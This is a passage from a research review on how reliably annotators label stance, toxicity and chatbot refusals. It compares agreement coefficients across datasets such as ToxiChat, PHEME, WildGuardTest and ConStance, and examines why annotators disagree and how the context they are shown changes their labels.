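Workers agreed less about the chatbots' replies than about people's. Alpha fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for offensiveness and from 0.26 to 0.18 for stance. Baheti and colleagues attribute this to incoherence, since workers judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's to be implausible. Each alpha fell by roughly 30%, so incoherence seems to have reduced agreement on both labels about equally. Current chatbots rarely give incoherent replies, so there is little reason to expect the same drop today.

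Combining the five workers' labels gave much better results. Baheti and colleagues counted a comment as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five workers labelled it that way. They then compared the combined labels with those of an in-house annotator who had carefully labelled 40 threads. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance. The combined labels, which are the ones users of the dataset will see, therefore matched the annotator's slightly better for stance.

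Weak individual labels can produce a good combined one. With the error rates from the example above, a two-out-of-five rule would catch 95% of offensive comments and wrongly flag only 2% of safe ones, as long as the workers made their mistakes independently. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on 40 threads and one person's reading, and Baheti and colleagues don't say how they averaged F1 over the three stance classes. If the 0.94 is the share of correct labels, a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored about 0.89.

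The same project contains a second comparison that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. To test ways of making chatbots less agreeable toward offensive comments, the team had two in-house annotators judge replies from four chatbots in 250 threads. This time they labelled stance only toward the last comment in each thread, which had been selected as offensive. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 for stance and 0.76 for offensiveness, a gap of 0.02 compared with 0.20 in the first comparison. Raw agreement was 87.1% for stance and 92.3% for offensiveness.

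Several things changed at once, but the figures let us roughly separate their effects. Expected disagreement for offensiveness rose only from 0.30 to 0.32, so better class balance can't explain why agreement on it improved so much. The improvement probably came from more careful annotators. For stance, expected disagreement rose from 0.19 to 0.50 because about 31% of these replies took a side. Agreement on stance presumably improved because of the better annotators too, and improved further because of the better balance and the single target. The hardest label for these annotators was whether a reply was plausible, with a kappa of only 0.40.

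### Comparisons that favour stance

An older study of a debate forum found the opposite of the ToxiChat result. In *How can you say such things?!?*, Abbott, Walker and colleagues (2011) showed crowd workers about 10,000 replies, each paired with the passage it quoted from an earlier post. Five to seven workers rated each pair on sliders from −5 to 5, with no definitions of the terms. Alpha was 0.62 for whether the reply agreed or disagreed with the earlier post, but only 0.42 for whether the writer was respectful or insulting and 0.46 for whether the writer was nice or nasty.

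One of their examples suggests why. A poster insists that anyone who rejects the literal account of the Creation is calling God a liar, and another answers, "It's not a literal account unless you interpret it that way." The disagreement is obvious, but readers could find the tone either civil or dismissive. The workers also seem to have judged agreement and tone separately. Their ratings of insult and nastiness correlated at 0.84, while agreement correlated with each of them at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

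These alphas weight mismatches by distance, so the 0.62 isn't directly comparable to ToxiChat's 0.22, but the three sliders can be compared with each other because they all used the same scale. Class balance may again have affected the alphas. Workers read about half of the replies without a telltale opening word as disagreement, whereas in the debates on evolution, for example, 13% of replies attacked the other poster and 9% were nasty.

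Trained annotators produced a similar result on news comments. For *Finding Good Conversations Online* (Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues, 2017), 26 professional editors labelled 9,160 comments from Yahoo News, with three editors on each thread. Alpha was 0.80 for whether a comment agreed with another commenter, disagreed or added a new opinion. It was 0.63 for tone, a group of labels that includes "mean" and "sarcastic", and 0.50 for sentiment. Tone is a broader category than toxicity, and Yahoo had already removed the clearest cases, hateful and abusive comments, so the comparison applies more to mild rudeness than to abuse.

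Stance and toxicity labels can be almost equally reliable when both sets of classes are well balanced. *MemeCLIP* (2024) introduced a collection of 5,063 memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, about half of them hateful, with three stance classes of similar size. In the final round of labelling, Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 for hate and 0.75 for stance. If the stance classes were exactly equal in size, raw agreement would be about 87% for hate and 83% for stance. This is the reverse of ToxiChat, since stance has the lower percentage but not the lower coefficient. However, the stance labels in *MemeCLIP* describe stance toward a movement, not toward another message.

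Two other topic datasets give similar results. In the first round of labelling for *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021), a set of tweets about the 2020 US election, kappa was −0.02 for hateful or offensive speech and above 0.80 for stance toward Trump and Biden. The more recent *Mawqif-XT* has no toxicity label, but it does label sentiment, which, like toxicity, describes a single text. Its annotators agreed less on sentiment (kappa 0.485) than on stance (0.564).

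### Refusals and harmful answers

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), an AI safety paper, provides another direct comparison. It introduced WildGuardTest, a test set for software that screens conversations with chatbots. The set started with 1,725 pairs, each with a user's request and a chatbot's response. Three annotators judged every pair on whether the request was harmful, whether the response refused it, and whether the response was harmful.

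Refusal is a relational label because it depends on the request as well as the response. It also differs from harm. For example, a user might ask how to kill a Python process (a running program). A chatbot that declines to assist with violence has refused, and one that gives the command has complied, but neither response is harmful.

Fleiss's kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for the harmfulness of the request and 0.50 for the harmfulness of the response. Refusal, the relational label, was the most reliable by a wide margin. The order was the same in a separate check on 500 items from the training data, where GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 95% of items for refusal, 92% for the harmfulness of the request and 82% for the harmfulness of the response.

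The way the team made the data probably helped. They produced many of the responses by telling a model either to refuse or to comply, which yields plenty of both and makes most cases clear. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases. On a different test set, a program that only searched for a list of such phrases detected refusals with an F1 of 0.71. Although the label is defined by how the response relates to the request, most of the evidence for it is in the response, so an annotator can often recognize "I can't help with that" as a refusal without reading the request.

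Harmfulness has no comparable formula. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabelled a set of WildGuard's requests, 27.5% of the harmfulness labels changed. This overstates the rate for ordinary requests, because the sample consisted of borderline cases that a strong screening model had got wrong. If "wrong" meant disagreeing with the existing label, the sample would also have included unusually many labelling mistakes. Even so, a label that seems to describe a single text can be quite unstable.

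In a later audit of 185 responses, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that both of its automatic judges matched the human labels more closely on refusal than on unsafe answers. Still, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) and *Code Red!* (2025) both found that a common point of dispute is whether a harmless, unhelpful answer counts as a refusal.

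### Are relational labels inherently less reliable?

| Same annotators, same material | Relational label | Toxicity or harm label |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiChat, crowd workers | Stance 0.22 | Offensiveness 0.42 |
| ToxiChat, in-house annotators | Stance 0.74 | Offensiveness 0.76 |
| Debate forum (Abbott and colleagues) | Agreement 0.62 | Insult 0.42; nastiness 0.46 |
| Yahoo comments (Napoles and colleagues) | Agreement 0.80 | Tone 0.63 |
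| Pride memes (*MemeCLIP*) | Stance 0.75 | Hate 0.74 |
| WildGuardTest (Rao and colleagues) | Refusal 0.72 | Harmful request 0.55; harmful response 0.50 |

The coefficients differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. If needing a second text made a label inherently less reliable, the relational label should be less reliable in most rows. It is clearly less reliable in one row, about as reliable in two and more reliable in three. Rare labels may account for all of the difference in the row where it is clearly less reliable.

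A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Annotators who judge how one text relates to another have an additional text to misread, so they may make some errors they would not make on a single text, and these studies don't rule that out. But toxicity annotators must decide how rude a comment has to be before it counts as toxic, and that seems to reduce agreement at least as much as the second text does. Isolating the effect of the second text would take a study with equally common classes and equally clear definitions, and none of these studies comes close.

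The toxicity labels also depend partly on context. ToxiChat's workers saw the whole thread when they judged offensiveness, and 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment were labelled offensive. Some of those replies were surely offensive on their own, but others may have been labelled offensive only because of what they agreed with. If so, workers who disagreed about the stance of those replies would also have disagreed about their offensiveness, and the comparison would understate how reliable toxicity labels based only on a comment's own text can be.

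### What predicts agreement better

Class balance is the best-supported predictor of kappa and alpha because of the prevalence effect, which lowers both when one class dominates. Stance labels scored lowest on these measures where 90% of the labels were neutral and scored well where the classes were closer in size. Balance is a weaker predictor of raw agreement, which was higher for ToxiChat's imbalanced stance labels than for its offensiveness labels.

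A clear target also seems to help. Abbott and colleagues chose replies with quotations because a quotation shows what the reply is answering, and ToxiChat's in-house annotators had to consider only the last comment. The best evidence comes from the Yahoo data, where the same editors also labelled agreement across whole threads. They had to decide, for instance, whether a thread showed continual disagreement or moved from disagreement to agreement. Alpha for these labels was 0.52, lower than the 0.80 for single comments and the 0.62 for the general type of thread, which included "flamewar" as an option.

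That order did not hold when Napoles and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 threads from the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of online debates that Walker, Fox Tree and colleagues describe in *A Corpus for Research on Deliberation and Debate*. Alpha was 0.53 for agreement and 0.48 for type. The editors never had to record which commenter a Yahoo comment agreed with, so their high agreement on single comments may have hidden cases in which they had different targets in mind. The drop at thread level may come from having to sum up a whole conversation.

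Explicit wording is the other likely predictor. Stock refusals are the best example, and ordinary replies rarely contain anything as dependable. Abbott and colleagues picked many of their replies by opening word, but these words were only a moderate guide. Workers read 66% of replies that began with "no" as disagreement and 73% of those that began with "yes" as agreement. A reply that begins with "no" may be agreeing with a negative statement, as in "No, they never do." Kiesling and colleagues predicted affect, investment and alignment from the words in Reddit comments with only moderate accuracy.

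These three features tend to occur together, and no study has varied them one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. They are still a better basis for planning than whether a label is relational or intrinsic. A team could learn more about how reliable its stance labels will be from a small pilot than from any published alpha for toxicity. The pilot would measure how many replies take a side and how often a second annotator confirms each "agree".

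## Why do annotators disagree about stance?

Annotators disagree about stance for four main reasons. They may have different targets in mind, draw the boundary of the neutral class in different places, interpret an implied or ironic reply differently, or give different weight to the attitudes in a mixed reply. Several of these reasons can apply to the same reply, and there is little evidence on how much each contributes overall. Careless mistakes add to the disagreement.

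### Unclear targets

Suppose Ana posts that the council has approved closing Mill Street. Ben answers, "No it hasn't, the vote is next month," and Carla replies to Ben, "Exactly." Carla agrees with Ben and so denies Ana's report. An annotator who takes Ben's message as the target will choose "support", and one who takes Ana's will choose "deny", even though both understood what Carla meant.

Zubiaga and colleagues dealt with this problem in PHEME by collecting two stance labels for every nested reply (a reply to another reply). One label records the reply's stance toward the opening tweet, and the other records its stance toward the tweet it directly answers. Crowd workers saw all three tweets together, along with a title for the rumour. In the pilot, 103 of the 208 replies were nested.

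Both labels are necessary because neither follows from the other. If Dev had answered Ben with "There's no vote next month", Dev would have disagreed with Ben without confirming Ana's report, since the council might have dropped the plan. When the opening tweet denies the rumour it mentions, agreeing with the tweet means denying the rumour. Zubiaga and colleagues used a fixed rule to convert stance on the tweet into stance on the rumour, instead of leaving that to the workers.

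Under Derczynski and colleagues' rule, the target is always the rumour, but an annotator can still mistakenly judge a reply against the post it answers. It isn't clear how often that happens, because PHEME has one published agreement figure for the stance of replies rather than one for each target. Instructions don't fully prevent such mistakes. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, researchers told annotators to consider the speaker's own emotions and not those of other people the speaker mentioned, but some disagreements still arose because an annotator had overlooked the right target.

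### The border of the neutral class

Suppose Dev instead replies to Ana, "They did the same to the high street where I grew up." One annotator may find this irrelevant to Mill Street, another may find it neutral, and a third may read "did the same to" as a complaint.

The neutral class includes irrelevant, mixed and noncommittal replies, which have little in common except that none clearly takes a side. Annotators therefore can't picture a typical neutral reply, and have to decide how much evidence they need before they count a reply as taking a side. For example, under the guidelines by Ameen and colleagues, "neutral" is mainly for comments that don't "clearly" support or oppose the claim, so each coder has to judge what counts as clear.

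In *Will-They-Won't-They* (2020), a large set of tweets about company mergers, annotators disagreed most often about whether to label a tweet "support" or "comment". In *AraStance* (2021), annotators compared Arabic articles with claims and disagreed mainly about the "discuss" label, which they confused with both "agree" and "unrelated". In one case, about the rescue of children trapped in a cave, two annotators chose "unrelated" because the article did not mention Egypt's involvement, while the third chose "discuss" because the article covered the same event. They apparently agreed about what the article contained and disagreed only about how closely it had to match the claim.

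In *Mawqif-XT*, 66.12% of the disagreements about stance were between "none" and one of the two sides. With three labels, two of the three possible pairs include "none", so disagreements spread evenly over the pairs would give 67%. The figure is therefore not strong evidence that the neutral class causes the disagreement. In the remaining third of the disagreements, annotators presumably chose opposite sides. Since annotators disagreed on 37% of the tweets, this would be about one tweet in eight.

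### Implied and ironic replies

A shop owner writes under Ana's message, "Brilliant. Another plan the council has really thought through." Most people would read this as sarcasm, but a coder who has seen many sincere council supporters in the thread might not. Ameen and colleagues ask coders to judge substance rather than tone, but this helps only if the coder has already noticed the sarcasm.

Quieter replies can be harder still. Suppose the shop owner had written, "Fine, if that's what everyone wants." This could be mild acceptance or barely hidden annoyance. In *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), a test of implied feeling in Chinese discourse, annotators disagreed most about this boundary, which accounted for 20.9% of the disagreements between pairs of annotators. The next two boundaries, at 9.1% each, were between sincere approval and polite formulas, and between open and veiled hostility.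 A scheme with fewer classes would remove those two problems by merging readings on the same side, but it wouldn't help with the shop owner's "Fine", which could fall on either side.

A text can also convey a stance without stating an opinion. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) describes messages that read like news reports but signal a stance through their vocabulary and the armed groups or governments they mention. Annotators labelled such messages inconsistently, even though every channel in the study was politically committed.

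Two other projects suggest, though less directly, that implied stance causes disagreement. For *AlignSurvey* (2025), three social science researchers labelled 644 segments of dialogue, and their remaining disagreements came mainly from sarcastic or ambivalent statements and from jargon. In *#Brexit* (2020), annotators' agreement about Twitter users' stances fell over successive phases of the debate. The paper suggests that people may have begun to express their opinions less explicitly, but the topics also changed, so other explanations are possible.

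### Several attitudes in one label

Another neighbour tells Ana, "Great for the air, terrible for the shops." Both opinions are clear, but an annotator who has to choose one label must decide which matters more, with no indication in the reply.

Zhang calls this the projection problem. On this account, annotators first judge each aspect of the target, or "dimension", and then compress those judgements into one label. Zhang's example is again a text that accepts climate science but opposes a carbon tax. If the target is "Climate change is a real concern", one annotator might choose "favor" because the text accepts the science, and two might choose "against" because it opposes the tax. The majority label is then "against", and the first annotator appears to have made a mistake.

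To test the idea, Zhang had the three graduate students label each of the 300 texts (60 per target) overall and on each of three dimensions. For school closures, the dimensions were health and safety, equity and access, and criticism of government policy. Students could answer "not applicable" if a text did not address a dimension. The table shows their agreement in AC1.

| Target | Options, without "not applicable" | Overall label | Average of the three dimensions | Lowest dimension |
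|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 3 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 2 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Anthony Fauci | 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Legalization of abortion | 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Joe Biden | 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Annotators agreed more on each of the 15 dimensions than on the overall label for the same target. The gap was largest for school closures and smallest for Biden, as one would expect if a policy has more separable parts than a politician whom people mostly either back or oppose. The result doesn't depend on the choice of AC1, because raw agreement shows the same pattern. It was 47% on the overall label and 78% on the dimensions for school closures, compared with 93% and 96% for Biden. The result doesn't depend on the number of options either, since school closures and Fauci both had three options and the gap was still much larger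 for school closures.

The sample is small. A raw agreement of 93% on Biden means that the students split on about six of the 60 texts, and the difference between 93% and 96% is about three texts. The gap for school closures is too large to be due to chance. But Zhang's significance test (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence because it treats the 15 comparisons as independent, even though the three dimensions of each target share the same texts and overall label. With one comparison per target, all five would go in the observed direction by chance one time in 32.

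A more serious problem is that Zhang left every "not applicable" answer out of the agreement figures. Suppose two annotators both judge a dimension on 30 texts and match on 26, an agreement of 87%. On another 15 texts, only one of them thinks the dimension comes up. If those count as mismatches, agreement falls to 26 out of 45, or 58%. Disagreements about whether a text takes a position, which also make the neutral class troublesome, count in full against the overall label for school closures but are partly left out of the figures for the dimensions. Zhang doesn't report how often the students answered "not applicable", so the size of this effect is unknown.

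The dimensions also came from the same 300 texts. A language model extracted recurring themes from them, and the research team settled on the final list, so the dimensions may fit new texts less well. They also don't match Zhang's own example of a text that accepts the science and rejects the tax. The climate dimensions were biodiversity, government policy and public awareness, and none covered whether climate change is real, so such a text would not necessarily show up as a conflict.

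A simpler explanation for the results is that narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. Agreement was lowest on vague dimensions such as "political polarization" for Fauci, which fits both this explanation and Zhang's. A better test would be to check whether the students disagreed about the overall label mainly on texts that took opposing stances on different dimensions. Zhang's data probably allow this comparison, but the paper doesn't include it. The projection problem is surely real for replies like the neighbour's, but the study doesn't establish how much disagreement it causes.

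### Carelessness or a different reading?

Asking annotators to label the same items again can separate accidental errors from real differences in interpretation. An annotator who reads silence as consent will probably do so again two weeks later, but is unlikely to repeat a misplaced click.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, tried this with 16 crowd workers and a two-week interval. The workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks. One task was natural language inference, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None of the tasks was stance, but inference labels, like stance labels, describe a relation and include a neutral class.

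| Task | Agreement with other workers | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

If workers differed only through random slips, the two columns would be the same, because a worker's second label would be no closer to their first than a colleague's label was. The difference between the columns therefore reflects lasting differences between people. For inference it is 14 points, about a third of all the disagreement on that task, and for each of the other tasks it is less than a fifth of the disagreement. The rest is the kind of disagreement that also appeared when one worker labeled the same item twice.

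Some of that remainder has causes other than carelessness. An annotator who finds "Fine, if that's what everyone wants" evenly balanced may read it carefully both times and still choose one side today and the other in two weeks. The figures overstate ordinary inconsistency because Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed. Memory could lower the figures by helping workers repeat their first answers, though less so after two weeks than after a few minutes.

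Abercrombie and colleagues tried to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual items, without success. They reasoned that if people disagree with one another but stick to their own labels, the item is probably subjective. If people also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work. But when two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, their categories had no clear relation to either measure (p = 0.26). The researchers also barely agreed with each other on the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Sampling error was probably part of the problem. With 16 workers, an item's self-agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to classify single items reliably, so the method is better suited to comparing whole tasks.

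A changed label can also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. They agreed with their own earlier labels at an average alpha of 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between people. According to the paper, perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in skill. Experts were more consistent than non-experts (0.51 against 0.39), so experience seems to reduce the noise but not eliminate it.

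Relabeling results can also mislead, depending on which items are chosen. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. The annotators may have learned to apply the scale in the same way. But the researchers had picked many of the texts because the first scores were far apart, and such texts tend to include unusually bad first scores, so new scores would be closer together even if the annotators applied the scale as before.

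### Disagreement about inference

Another approach is to collect many more labels for each item. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 crowd workers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one value. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters, and a new group of workers should split the same way.

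Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed unreliable workers, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They held back ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. For about 20% of the pairs, the second model found a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better. In one example, people were divided over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the study supports the view that one label is adequate for most items but misleading for a sizeable minority. The 20% figure may be somewhat high, because fitting a single lopsided cluster can also take two bell curves.

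Two stable clusters don't prove that both readings are correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) makes this point about sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "She finished the book", where she may have been reading or writing it. Crowd workers disagreed about what followed from such sentences, but usually only one label was right. The paper attributes the disagreement to workers' difficulty imagining a different scenario.

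Asking annotators to explain their labels helps here. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it.

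By this test, 37.6% of the pairs contained at least one error. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels rejected by the annotators who had assigned them. Much of the variation remained, since the pairs still averaged 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but this rule removes unpopular readings and would raise agreement even if those readings were sound.

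One weakness of the test is that annotators reviewed their own reasons alongside everyone else's, so some may have changed their minds because they were persuaded, not because they had made a mistake. In one pair, the first sentence gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as" 5 or 6 cents, and the second puts it at up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation, while two colleagues accepted it.

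Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data and concluded that the disagreement came more from stable differences between annotators than from difficult items. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only four annotators and they differed mainly in how strictly they judged explanations (a standard deviation of 1.08 in the statistical model). They hardly differed in how acceptable their own labels were to others (0.13). When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus label as errors, the items varied more (0.74) than the annotators (0.30).

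It is also hard to predict which items will divide annotators. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each. For one pair, annotators judged whether "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful" follows from a statement that such offices can be very helpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 said it did, 26 saw a contradiction and 49 chose neither. Features such as negation and words like "most" explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across pairs.

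*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of unstated arguments in tweets, suggests a more practical distinction between mistakes and real disagreement. In its data, inconsistent labels tended to arise where annotators could have looked up the answer but found it laborious, while real disagreement arose where there was nothing to look up. By that standard, a wrong label for Carla's "Exactly" is probably a mistake, because the annotator could have checked which message she was answering. Checking the thread may not settle what the shop owner meant by "Fine".

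This is one reason check questions can remove careful annotators along with careless ones. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a plan to use 12 sentence pairs as check questions because five earlier annotators had agreed on the label for each pair. New annotators gave a range of labels even for these pairs, and backed them with legitimate explanations.

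## How does the context annotators see change the label?

Researchers can show annotators a reply alone, with its parent message (the message it answers) or with the whole thread. They can also add information about the author, such as a profile, earlier posts or party registration. An annotator can use the thread to see what Carla's "Exactly" refers to, and her other posts to learn what she thinks about traffic in general. Both kinds of context can change the label, but more context doesn't always make it more accurate.

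### The same tweets in six contexts

*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) tested six kinds of context on 562 tweets from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Everyone who wrote the tweets was a registered Democrat or Republican. Crowd workers judged whether each tweet's author supported Trump or Clinton, and the researchers reduced their answers to three labels: Trump, Clinton and neutral. At least three workers labelled each tweet in each context.

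One of the paper's examples is a tweet whose author is settling in for a debate and hopes for an adult conversation. The tweet favours neither candidate, but the author's profile mentions enjoying Hillary Clinton. A worker who saw the profile would find the tweet much easier to label.

To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 318 other users themselves, using everything they could find about each one. They then trained a separate program on the majority labels from each context and tested it on those users. The F1 scores below therefore measure the programs' accuracy directly and the workers' accuracy only indirectly.

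| Shown with the tweet | Labels that match the majority | F1 of the trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 0.61 |
| Name, handle and picture | 83% | 0.68 |
| The same plus the profile description | 82% | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 84% | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 88% | 0.70 |
| Party registration | 88% | 0.68 |

Adding previous political tweets as context improved both annotator agreement and the program's performance. Smaller differences in F1 may be noise, since adding the profile description seems to have made the program perform worse.

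Showing workers the tweeter's party registration raised agreement just as much, but partly because workers often relied on the party and neglected the tweet. Joseph and colleagues found this pattern when they inspected 90 tweets whose labels differed between contexts. Such workers could easily mislabel a registered Republican who disliked Trump.

The paper also reports that agreement fell to 77% when the researchers pooled all six contexts, and that the six majority labels were identical for only 43% of tweets. These figures are weak evidence that context changes labels, because they could be about as low if it had no effect. Agreement with the majority tends to fall as more people vote. Three people who flip coins match their own majority 75% of the time on average, and 18 people only 59%. If context had no effect, then with two labels and the average agreement in the table, pooled agreement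 would be roughly 75% to 81%, and all six majorities would match on 41% to 56% of tweets.

The paper's statistical model, ConStance, provides better evidence. It assumes that each author has a true stance, that the context distorts how it appears, and that each worker then adds errors. It estimates these distortions while training a classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.77. For an author the model classified as a Trump supporter, an ideal worker with no context would choose "Trump" about 65% of the time, "neutral" about 35%, and "Clinton" almost never. Missing context thus hid stances more often than it reversed them. However, some of this pattern is built in, because the researchers set the expected share of neutral authors at only 1%.

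### Are annotators right about the author?

The researchers' own labels in that study were still guesses about what the writers thought. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), Joseph, Shugars and colleagues could check labels for tweets against their writers' answers to a survey about Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the Americans surveyed gave their Twitter handles, and five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of them. Two people judged each tweet, and a third settled disagreements.

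The comparison left out tweets on which either annotator had no confidence. With neutral answers excluded, labels of "anti-vaccine", "anti-mask", "anti-lockdown" and "pro-Trump" matched the survey over 90% of the time. The opposite labels matched less often. About 30% of the Twitter users labelled "pro-vaccine" or "pro-mask" and about 25% of those labelled "anti-Trump" had given the opposite answer in the survey.

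These rates depend on the sample. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of pro, anti and neutral respondents on each target, although 43% of all respondents were pro-vaccine and 14% were anti-vaccine. If annotators made mistakes at the same rates among all respondents, about 12% of "pro-vaccine" labels would be wrong instead of 30%, but the accuracy of "anti-vaccine" labels would fall from 90% to about 75%.

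Annotators almost never recognized the authors who were neutral in the survey. A neutral respondent might be somewhat likely to get vaccinated, whereas annotators mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no clue about the author's stance. The same label therefore covered both undecided authors and uninformative tweets.

Some of the mismatches have causes other than annotator error. Many people answered the vaccine questions before a vaccine was available and tweeted months later, when they got vaccinated. The delay can't be the whole explanation, because the same person's answers to two surveys matched much more often than a tweet and a survey answer separated by the same amount of time. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may also express different views on Twitter than in a survey. The questions also differed. Respondents counted as "pro-mask" if they said they were closely following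 the guidelines on masks, which people can do even if they resent them.

Low confidence was a useful sign that annotators might disagree. When at least one annotator was very confident, Krippendorff's alpha was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. It was 0.40 for the 61% of lockdown tweets on which neither annotator was very confident. Some of these tweets came from parents exhausted by homeschooling, and many such parents supported the lockdowns anyway.

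### Errors that other tweets reveal

Researchers who can't survey a tweet's author can read more of the author's tweets. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (Xiao, Zhao and Shu, 2025) did this for 491 tweets from SemEval-2016, looking for two more tweets by each author, preferably on the same target. Three annotators then decided the author's stance from all three tweets. Their label differed from the original for 156 tweets, or 32%. The rate was 44% for feminism, 42% for abortion and 19% for climate change. For atheism the paper reports 29.3%, but its counts (30 of 133) give 23%.

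Xiao and colleagues call all of these label errors, but they are of different kinds. Many tweets about abortion contained the hashtag #repealthe8th, which calls for removing an anti-abortion amendment from the Irish constitution. The original annotators often labelled these tweets as opposing legal abortion. They misread the text, and anyone who knew Irish politics could have corrected the labels without seeing another tweet.

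Other tweets gave no evidence of a stance, even to a well-informed reader. Under the new guidelines, if one of the three tweets took a side and the other two were unclear, annotators labelled the author as taking that side. If the original tweet had been labelled "none", it would then count as mislabelled, even though "none" may have described its content fairly.

The 32% also includes ordinary disagreement between annotators. No group relabelled the original tweets alone, so the effect of the extra tweets is unknown. The method also assumes that people kept the same opinion for up to about two years, which is a safer assumption for abortion than it would have been for vaccines in 2020. As further support, the paper reports that GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, matched 92% of the new labels but only 65% of the old ones when it read all three tweets. But the new annotators had read the same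 three tweets, so the result mainly means that the model and the annotators drew the same conclusions from them.

### What the text says and what its author believes

Much of the dispute about errors comes from confusing whether a message takes a side with whether its author does. For example, Dev, who has campaigned for months to close Mill Street, might reply to Ana with "When is the vote?" Joseph and colleagues' 2017 paper defines stance as a stable property of the user, so a worker who correctly saw no stance in the reply itself would be making an error under that definition.

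The context annotators need depends on whether researchers want to label the text or its author's belief. To learn how a rumour spreads or whether a reply endorsed a claim, researchers need a label for the text, so annotators should see the parent message, as much of the thread as the target requires, and an explanation of local terms. To estimate how many people support the closure, researchers need to know what Dev believes, and Dev's earlier posts are more useful than the thread. Those posts can bias a label for the text, because annotators may read Dev's known opinion into a plain question. Party registration seems to have had that effect on some of the ConStance workers.

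ConStance can't show what the parent message contributes, because the researchers removed all replies. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) provides the closest evidence. It uses 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments in which the parent or the reply contained a hateful word. Annotators labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (which challenges or condemns hate in another comment) or neutral. One group saw the parent and another did not. In one pair, the parent suggests hitting a woman in the face with a chair, and the reply is "A brick is more effective." Annotators labelled this reply neutral when they saw it alone and hate when they also saw the parent.

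| Label with the parent shown | Same label without it | Most common other label without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57% | Neutral (34%) |
| Counter-hate | 26% | Neutral (55%) |
| Neutral | 82% | Hate (10%) |

Counter-hate labels depended on seeing the parent comment far more than hate labels did, as expected, since counter-hate is defined by its relation to another comment. The two labels were almost equally common when annotators saw the parent, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. The paper states that judgements changed for most comments, but its percentages imply a change for about 38%. Some of those changes must be ordinary disagreement between annotators, since different people labelled the replies in each condition.

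### Does the parent message change toxicity labels?

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, ran a similar experiment with 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Three crowd workers judged each comment alone, and three others judged it alongside the parent comment and the discussion title. The label changed for 13 comments, of which 9 became toxic and 4 stopped being toxic. The 9-to-4 split could easily be chance, but context also raised the share of comments labeled toxic in larger samples, from 0.6% of 10,000 comments to 1.5% of another 10,000.

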